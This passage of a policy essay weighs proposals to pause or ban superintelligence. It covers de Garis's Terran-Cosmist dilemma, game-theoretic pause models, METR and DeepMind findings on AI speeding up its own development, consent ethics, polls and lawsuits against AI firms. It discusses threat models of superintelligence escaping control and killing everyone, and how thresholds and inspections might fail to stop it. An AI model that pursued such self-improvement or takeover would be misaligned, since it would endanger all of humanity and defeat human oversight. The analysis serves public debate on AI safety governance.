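The proposed prohibition on superintelligence would cover systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contrasts these with AI tools, which it presents as a way to help people flourish, so the proposal is close to Aguirre's. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter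 65*.

One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stresses that this is a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. A ban with conditions for ending it is still a kind of pause, but of unknown length. The practical difference is that a six-month pause ends unless somebody renews it, whereas the prohibition continues until somebody shows that its conditions for ending have been met.

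This default makes the ban safer, but it could make the ban permanent. The signers don't define a broad consensus or say who would measure it. A treaty could appoint a panel of scientists and require, say, four fifths of them to agree, but governments would then fight over who sat on the panel. Scientists might also not be able to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying something fairly close to it. Governments would then have to decide how close researchers could go, which brings back the problem of stopping just short of superintelligence.

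### The case that the middle will collapse

Someone who expects all these options to fail can defend de Garis as follows. Nobody will agree on where to stop. Even if people agree, machines will improve in small steps and may pass the limit before anyone notices. Companies and armies that go slightly further than their rivals will gain an advantage. As computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to pass the limit every year. And as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, the final steps to superintelligence could happen very quickly. A loose rule will therefore end in superintelligence, while a rule strict enough to prevent it will have to stop almost all progress in AI, which amounts to refusing.

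The lack of a natural threshold is the least serious of these difficulties. Nothing special happens to a car at 31 miles an hour, but a limit of 30 still saves lives. People who disagree about where the danger begins can still agree on a line well below it. A line that low also rules out some machines that would have been safe and useful. Someone who thinks those machines could save many lives will want the line higher, so the argument is about how much caution is worth.

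Failing to notice that a threshold has been crossed is a bigger problem. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

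This supports the collapse argument, because a company that knows its own models better than any regulator may have crossed a threshold months before announcing it. But an early warning threshold is meant to come well before the danger, so that a late discovery isn't a disaster. Outsiders with good access also found the possible mistake within four months. Officials can allow for such delays by setting the threshold earlier and checking more often, though they can do little about a model that suddenly gains a dangerous ability between checks.

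### When rivals won't stop

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. This is good evidence that a company won't keep to a pause for long when its rivals are free to continue, but much weaker evidence about a pause that binds all of them.

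Whether a shared pause can work depends on what the competitors want, as a made-up example shows. Two companies each value survival at 100 and reaching superintelligence first at another 10, which they share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both pause, 15% if one races and 16% if both race. The table shows each company's expected payoff.

| | If the other pauses | If the other races |
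|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 99.75 | 85 |
| It races | 93.5 | 88.2 |

Each company does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. It should pause whenever it thinks the other is more than about 34% likely to pause. Inspections that let each see what the other is doing could then be enough for both to pause, without either becoming less selfish.

Now suppose getting there first is worth 30. A company that races while the other pauses expects 110.5, slightly more than the 109.25 it expects if both pause. If the other races, it gets 96.6 by racing too and only 85 by pausing. Racing is now better in either case, so both companies race and each end up with 96.6. Inspection won't help, because each would race even if it were sure the other had stopped. Somebody has to punish racing to keep the shared pause going, but a fine worth slightly more than 1.25 would be enough.

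Company leaders talk as if they were in the first situation. Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's call in September, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports, and Altman promised to give evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also supported it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But a company that intended to race would also have every reason to endorse a slowdown, since doing so requires little of it. Accepting inspectors and then delaying a profitable model would be much better evidence.

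The rival armies that worried de Garis would be harder to inspect than companies because they keep their work secret, but inspection would still be possible. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile bases while both still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Missiles are easier to count than computer programs, so an agreement on AI would probably have to start with physical things such as chips and data centres.

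### Cheaper computing

A cap on computing power, like the one Aguirre proposes, gets weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, so a model that once needed 10²⁷ operations would need about 10²⁴. To keep models of that ability out of reach, regulators would have to halve the cap every year. Eventually the cap would affect ordinary businesses, and perhaps people's own computers.

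De Garis wrote that stopping the research would take a police state able to search the private homes of suspected Cosmists. He would probably be right if anyone could build a superintelligence on a laptop. But the most advanced models still depend on huge data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide, and only a handful of companies can make the best chips. While that remains true, inspectors can visit a few hundred sites instead of searching people's homes.

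So cheaper computing limits how long such a rule can work, but even a twenty-year ban would give researchers time to study safety.

### AI that speeds up its own development

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If this happens fast enough, people may have too little time to notice a threshold, agree to stop, and enforce the agreement.

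The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the current speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though that share is also very uncertain.

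Employees using the best internal model said that they were around twelve times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Even if they were right about some tasks, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of the time it took before, so the company would go only twice as fast. The work that people still do by themselves sets the limit.

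METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though it isn't confident about this. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

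These findings mostly support the collapse argument. If officials halt development at a point they believe is one year short of danger, but progress is twice as fast as they think, they have only six months. METR's range would give them four to nine months. The lack of a link to computing power also weakens the case for Aguirre's caps, which don't directly limit the discovery of better methods. But METR found that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, and as long as that is true, they can decide to stop.

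By contrast, Google DeepMind's report from October 2026 found that AI had not significantly accelerated research at the laboratory overall, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the production code, but people still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training has gone wrong. About 88% of code changes need some human work. An index based on 92 tests has risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

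That doesn't rule out a speed-up. The new rate is about 30% higher than the old one, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and a few months of data aren't enough to reliably distinguish a modest acceleration from chance. The share of code changes that people hand over to AI completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It would take more than eight years to reach 100% if it kept rising by the same number of points, but less than two if it kept growing by the same proportion, and two measurements aren't enough to predict which will happen.

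The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much less cautious a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he credits self-improvement with the recent leap in the abilities of the laboratory's models and promises to keep people in charge of the process. He was promoting those models, so the October figures deserve more weight than the interview, though they are older.

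Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence on three of four industry-wide measures that progress has sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this could cause a one-time increase in the rate of progress without starting a self-reinforcing process.

If progress doubles in speed and stays at that speed, ten years of progress at the old rate takes five years. If the speed doubles again each year, it takes two and a half. Pauses and inspections could probably cope with the first case. In the second, most of the preparation would have to be done before anyone could be sure it was necessary.

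### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom favours a short pause near the end of development, but he warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good. There are several ways this could happen:

- It begins too early, when the machines can't teach researchers much, and people lose patience before it would be most useful.
- It binds only the careful developers, and the careless ones take the lead.
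- Chips and methods go on improving, so the machines get better very suddenly when the pause ends.
- The work moves to secret or military laboratories, where outsiders can't see what is happening.
- The authority that enforces the pause becomes oppressive, or refuses to end it.
- Machines just short of superintelligence remain in use and help somebody make a weapon.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Governments could limit stocks of advanced chips during the pause and release them gradually afterwards, which would make a sudden jump less likely. Other remedies ease one problem but worsen another. Strict enforcement keeps careless developers from taking the lead, but it requires a more powerful authority. Starting late gives researchers better machines to study, but it increases the chance of missing the threshold. These problems are a good reason to prepare a pause carefully.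 They give little reason to assume that racing is safer, since careless developers, secret laboratories and new weapons are dangers in a race too.

### What governments have agreed

No international agreement prohibits superintelligence or limits how fast companies may develop it. MIRI's treaty is a draft, and Burnham's Manchester Compact is a proposal for 2027 that wouldn't forbid superintelligence. In September, Congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, and OpenAI has asked the US government to lead work on global standards. But NDTV notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed Amodei's slowdown.

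The evidence here counts against the claim that a pause or a ban is ready to use, but it doesn't show that governments can't agree. They usually negotiate after something has frightened them, and the first serious incidents with AI agents happened only this year. Most countries joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing. A ban on superintelligence that relied on trust could fail in the same way, and a single violation might be enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

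### What sort of choice it is

De Garis is trivially right that people either build a particular artilect or don't. The practical version of his claim is harder to dismiss. If one reckless company or country can make everyone else's caution pointless, a cautious developer may have no middle option. Anthropic's retreat from its promise suggests that single companies are already in roughly this position. But competition creates the dilemma, so a rule that binds all the competitors could remove it, though the dilemma could return if the rule failed. Whether there are only two choices therefore depends partly on who is choosing. A company may have to race or drop out even when governments acting together could still slow everyone down.

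Somebody also has to make a yes-or-no decision before each larger training run and each release of a more capable model. De Garis expected humanity to face one great decision after a long public debate, but in practice executives and officials make it in small pieces, most of which look harmless at the time. People who want to prevent superintelligence have to win every one of these smaller decisions, because a single approval could be enough to build it, and perhaps nobody will know at the time which one that is.

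## Who may accept the risk for everyone

The executives and officials who make these decisions risk other people's lives as well as their own. In de Garis's 2008 paper, the Terrans make this complaint about the Cosmists, calling them "supremely selfish" because artilects that turned on their makers would also kill the people who had opposed building them. But the war de Garis expects the Terrans to start would also kill billions of people who never agreed to it.

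Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on Earth (Fortune, 2026).

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is open to the same objection, because surgeons need the patient's consent. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient against her will would commit a crime, even if the operation doubled her life expectancy. Doctors do operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and close to death, but humanity can be asked whether it accepts the risk.

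### Three ways to justify imposing a risk

People impose risks on one another all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, but few people want to ban driving. A risk to others might be justified if they actually consent, if a fair procedure such as a vote authorises it, or if each of them can expect to gain more than they risk.

Medicine normally requires actual consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers extending this requirement to technology, but faces a problem that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had described. Hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto, but without one people can't opt out, so Hansson says they haven't given informed consent.

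A drug trial avoids this problem by limiting the risk to volunteers. Nobody knows how to do that with superintelligence. If building it required everyone's consent and one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people could each block it. De Garis's old proposal to send the Cosmists, who want to build superintelligence, to a distant planet is one of the few that would limit the risk to volunteers, and it would work only if the machines never came back.

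About two billion people are under fifteen and too young to consent. Parents can agree to dangerous surgery for a child who needs it, but no hospital would let them enter a healthy child in a trial with a one in ten chance of death because her grandfather might benefit. Future people can't consent at all. A strict requirement of actual consent would therefore forbid building superintelligence at any risk, but it would also forbid many ordinary acts. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. A workable veto would need a risk threshold below which nobody's permission is necessary, and people would have to agree on that threshold without giving everyone a veto over it.

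Häggström settles for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A clear advantage of a vote is that the majority would share the danger instead of imposing it only on a minority. But people who lose an ordinary election can try again, and they couldn't after a fatal launch. This is a good reason to require much more than 51% to approve a launch but only a bare majority to wait, since next year's voters can reconsider that decision.

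Holding a vote still requires deciding who counts. Children have the most years to lose but can't vote, although their parents may vote with them in mind. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous American vote couldn't give consent for the other 96%. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes strong public support a condition for lifting the ban it calls for, but doesn't specify which public.

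Voters would also have to decide how much risk to allow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. As Häggström warns, any such limit has to cover the whole series of models, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

The remaining standard, benefit to each person, best fits Bostrom's argument. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in a million and saves one in a thousand. Everyone has good reason to take it, including the people it will kill, because nobody knows in advance who they are. This standard deals better with children, since we can work out whether a risk is good for a child without asking her.

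The standard gives a strange result for future people, though. Anyone born after a launch lives in a world that survived it, so almost all of them will be glad it happened, however reckless it was. It's like asking only the survivors of Russian roulette whether the game was worth playing. If the launch kills everyone, the people who would otherwise have been born never exist, so they can't object. Under this standard, future people can count against a launch only if the survivors' lives are miserable.

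Benefiting people also isn't the same as having their permission, which a surgeon lacks if the patient has refused, even when the operation would help. It seems more reasonable to require both a vote and a benefit to each person, so that a majority can't approve a gamble that is bad for everyone else. But whether someone benefits depends on what the gamble is compared with. A launch next year may be better for a young woman than never building superintelligence, but much worse for her than a launch in twenty years.

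### The people who would take the chance

Refusing to build superintelligence also affects people who never agreed to that refusal. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them would have accepted a large risk for a chance of a cure. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, though superintelligence might not have prevented all of those deaths.

Dying people can't demand the launch of superintelligence as their right, even though they may die because of a delay. Many countries let dying patients try drugs that regulators haven't approved, but those patients risk only their own lives. No one has a right to a medicine that might also poison other patients.

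So neither building superintelligence nor refusing to build it has everyone's consent. Requiring consent favours refusal only if life without superintelligence is treated as the default, which needs nobody's permission. There is some reason to treat it that way, because a failed launch would kill healthy people, whereas patients whose cure comes too late are killed by their disease. But a ban would also stop people who want to save those patients.

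Counting lives gives a rough idea of how much a delay must lower the risk to be justified. If only people alive today count, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million deaths on average. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all 620 million deaths expected during a ten-year delay, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by about eight percentage points.

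### Old and sick, young and secure

The delay wouldn't harm everyone equally. Bostrom writes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than the comfortable and secure should. The old and sick may not live to see a later one, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain.

A simple example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a launch now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk at a rate of 10% a year. A person's yearly chance of dying is 0.1% at thirty and doubles every eight years, which is roughly realistic. The table shows the chance that people of different ages live until the launch and survive it.

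| Age now | Launch in 1 year (45% risk) | Launch in 16 years (10% risk) | Launch in 21 years (6% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 87% | 88% |
| 42 | 55% | 82% | 79% |
| 80 | 51% | 6% | 1% |

The best date is about 21 years away for the thirty-year-old and next year for the eighty-year-old. Waiting 16 years instead of one raises the thirty-year-old's chance by 32 percentage points and lowers the eighty-year-old's by 44.

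If people voted on the date and cared only about their own survival, the median voter's preferred date would win. The world's median adult is about 42, so that date would be 16 years away, and nearly all of today's eighty-year-olds would be dead by then. If parents also voted on behalf of their children, the date would be later still.

The result changes if the ballot offers only "now" and "never". In Bostrom's simplest model, even a newborn with 73 years ahead of her gains life expectancy from any launch with a risk below about 95%. Everyone in the table would therefore vote to launch now at a 50% risk, though all of them would do better by waiting at least a year. De Garis's two-way choice can thus produce a large majority for a launch date that nobody thinks is best, which gives whoever writes the question almost as much influence over the result as the voters have.

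Many people think policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have the most to gain from one. He considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, who could wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much smaller when he compares the average years people have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

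In the table, an eighty-year-old loses about 1.4 times as much from waiting 16 years as a thirty-year-old gains. But there are roughly seven people in their thirties for every person over eighty. If those were the only two groups, launching next year would be justified only if each old person counted about five times as much as each young one.

Old people may not be the worst off anyway. Bostrom examines several ways of deciding:

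- If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get priority, and the launch should be earlier.
- If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, the young get priority, and the launch should be later.
- If people whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off, the answer in rich countries is usually an earlier launch, because he expects medical progress to give today's children longer lives than today's eighty-year-olds.

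He rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old should get it just for being younger. That seems right, but in this example both would live equally long without the dose. If a launch next year killed an eighty-year-old and a child, the child would have had a much shorter life.

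Bostrom also ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. But if a launch kills everyone, a five-year-old will have had far less life than an eighty-year-old and will be among the worst off people who ever lived. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off therefore has a strong reason to wait. The argument for hurrying on behalf of the poor also assumes that they will get the new medicine soon. Bostrom acknowledges that the country that leads development may benefit more than others, but leaves that question aside.

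### What people have told pollsters

De Garis ended his lectures by asking audiences to vote yes or no on building artilects. In the question, he warned that very advanced artilects could choose to exterminate us, but he didn't say how likely this was or offer the option of building them later. He reports that the vote usually fell between 40/60 and 60/40, but gives no counts, dates or places.

Recent surveys have proper samples but ask different questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. It also found that 30% of respondents thought American AI companies should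 stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% thought the companies should slow down.

In an AP-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Politico's poll came closer to asking about extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in this online survey of 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but only 48% of respondents wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and didn't choose a pause. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that same week, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, likewise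 found that most people worried about harm but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

These polls asked about AI in general, not superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines people who would allow it once it is proven safe with people who never would, so it doesn't show how many Americans are Terrans.

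None of these results shows how much extinction risk people would accept. Concern depends partly on how likely a person thinks the danger is. A woman with cancer might be very concerned about AI and still accept a 5% risk for a cure, while a man who isn't concerned because he thinks AI is harmless might refuse a 1% risk if he believed it was real. People who answer "too fast" may also be worried about something other than extinction. One truck driver in the AP-NORC poll said his main worry was losing his job.

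A useful question would give a probability of extinction, describe the benefit, and let people choose a later launch with a lower risk. None of these surveys asked that. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse the gamble, but he cites no data. He may well be right, but around half of de Garis's audiences voted to build artilects after hearing a lecture about how artilects might kill everyone, which gives some reason for doubt.

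The polls offer a weak test of Bostrom's claim about age. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC survey, 70% of people under thirty thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged sixty or over. The difference is in the direction he would predict, but much smaller than the conflict of interests in his model, and the CBS poll found that opinions didn't closely follow age. Bostrom doesn't expect people's stated wishes to match their interests exactly, because they may disagree about the facts, care about grandchildren or future generations, or misjudge what is good for them.

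### Who decides now

For now, the companies mostly decide. Congress has not regulated the technology, though Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that this may change now that Democrats have won control of Congress. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of Americans said they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Some employees object too. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is over five times Aaronson's limit.

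On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court, seeking an order that would stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. According to the complaint, quoted by Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the companies themselves assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disasters that include the death of everyone on Earth. The nonprofits also cite a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Promising to compensate victims can often make it fairer to impose a risk, but no one would be left to compensate after human extinction.

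The lawsuit relies on a state law against unfair business practices, not directly on consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices that the plaintiffs allege are unlawful include developing superintelligence. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers or interferes with the public at large. This argument is close to the Terrans' complaint. No court had ruled by 13 November. If the plaintiffs win, a judge will have decided for billions of people who can't vote in California, but the companies already make such decisions without having to hear from anyone who objects.

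The federal government has stepped in at least once. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after its release in 2026, because tests had shown that the model was alarmingly good at cyberattacks. A couple of weeks later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Officials can therefore act quickly, but here they acted after the release, which could be too late with a machine able to kill everyone.

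Russell wants the decision to come earlier. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that developers should have to prove a system meets fixed safety conditions before they release it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines do. People accept the risk of flying without voting on each new aeroplane because a public authority sets the standard and voters can replace the politicians who oversee that authority. This procedure is fair in a way, and much more practical than a world referendum. But regulators learned what makes aeroplanes safe partly by investigating crashes, and they couldn't learn from human extinction in the same way. Somebody would also still have to decide how much extinction risk a licence may allow.

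The companies' leaders might welcome such a rule. Russell told Gilman that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. If they mean it, they are imposing on everyone a risk they would prefer nobody took.
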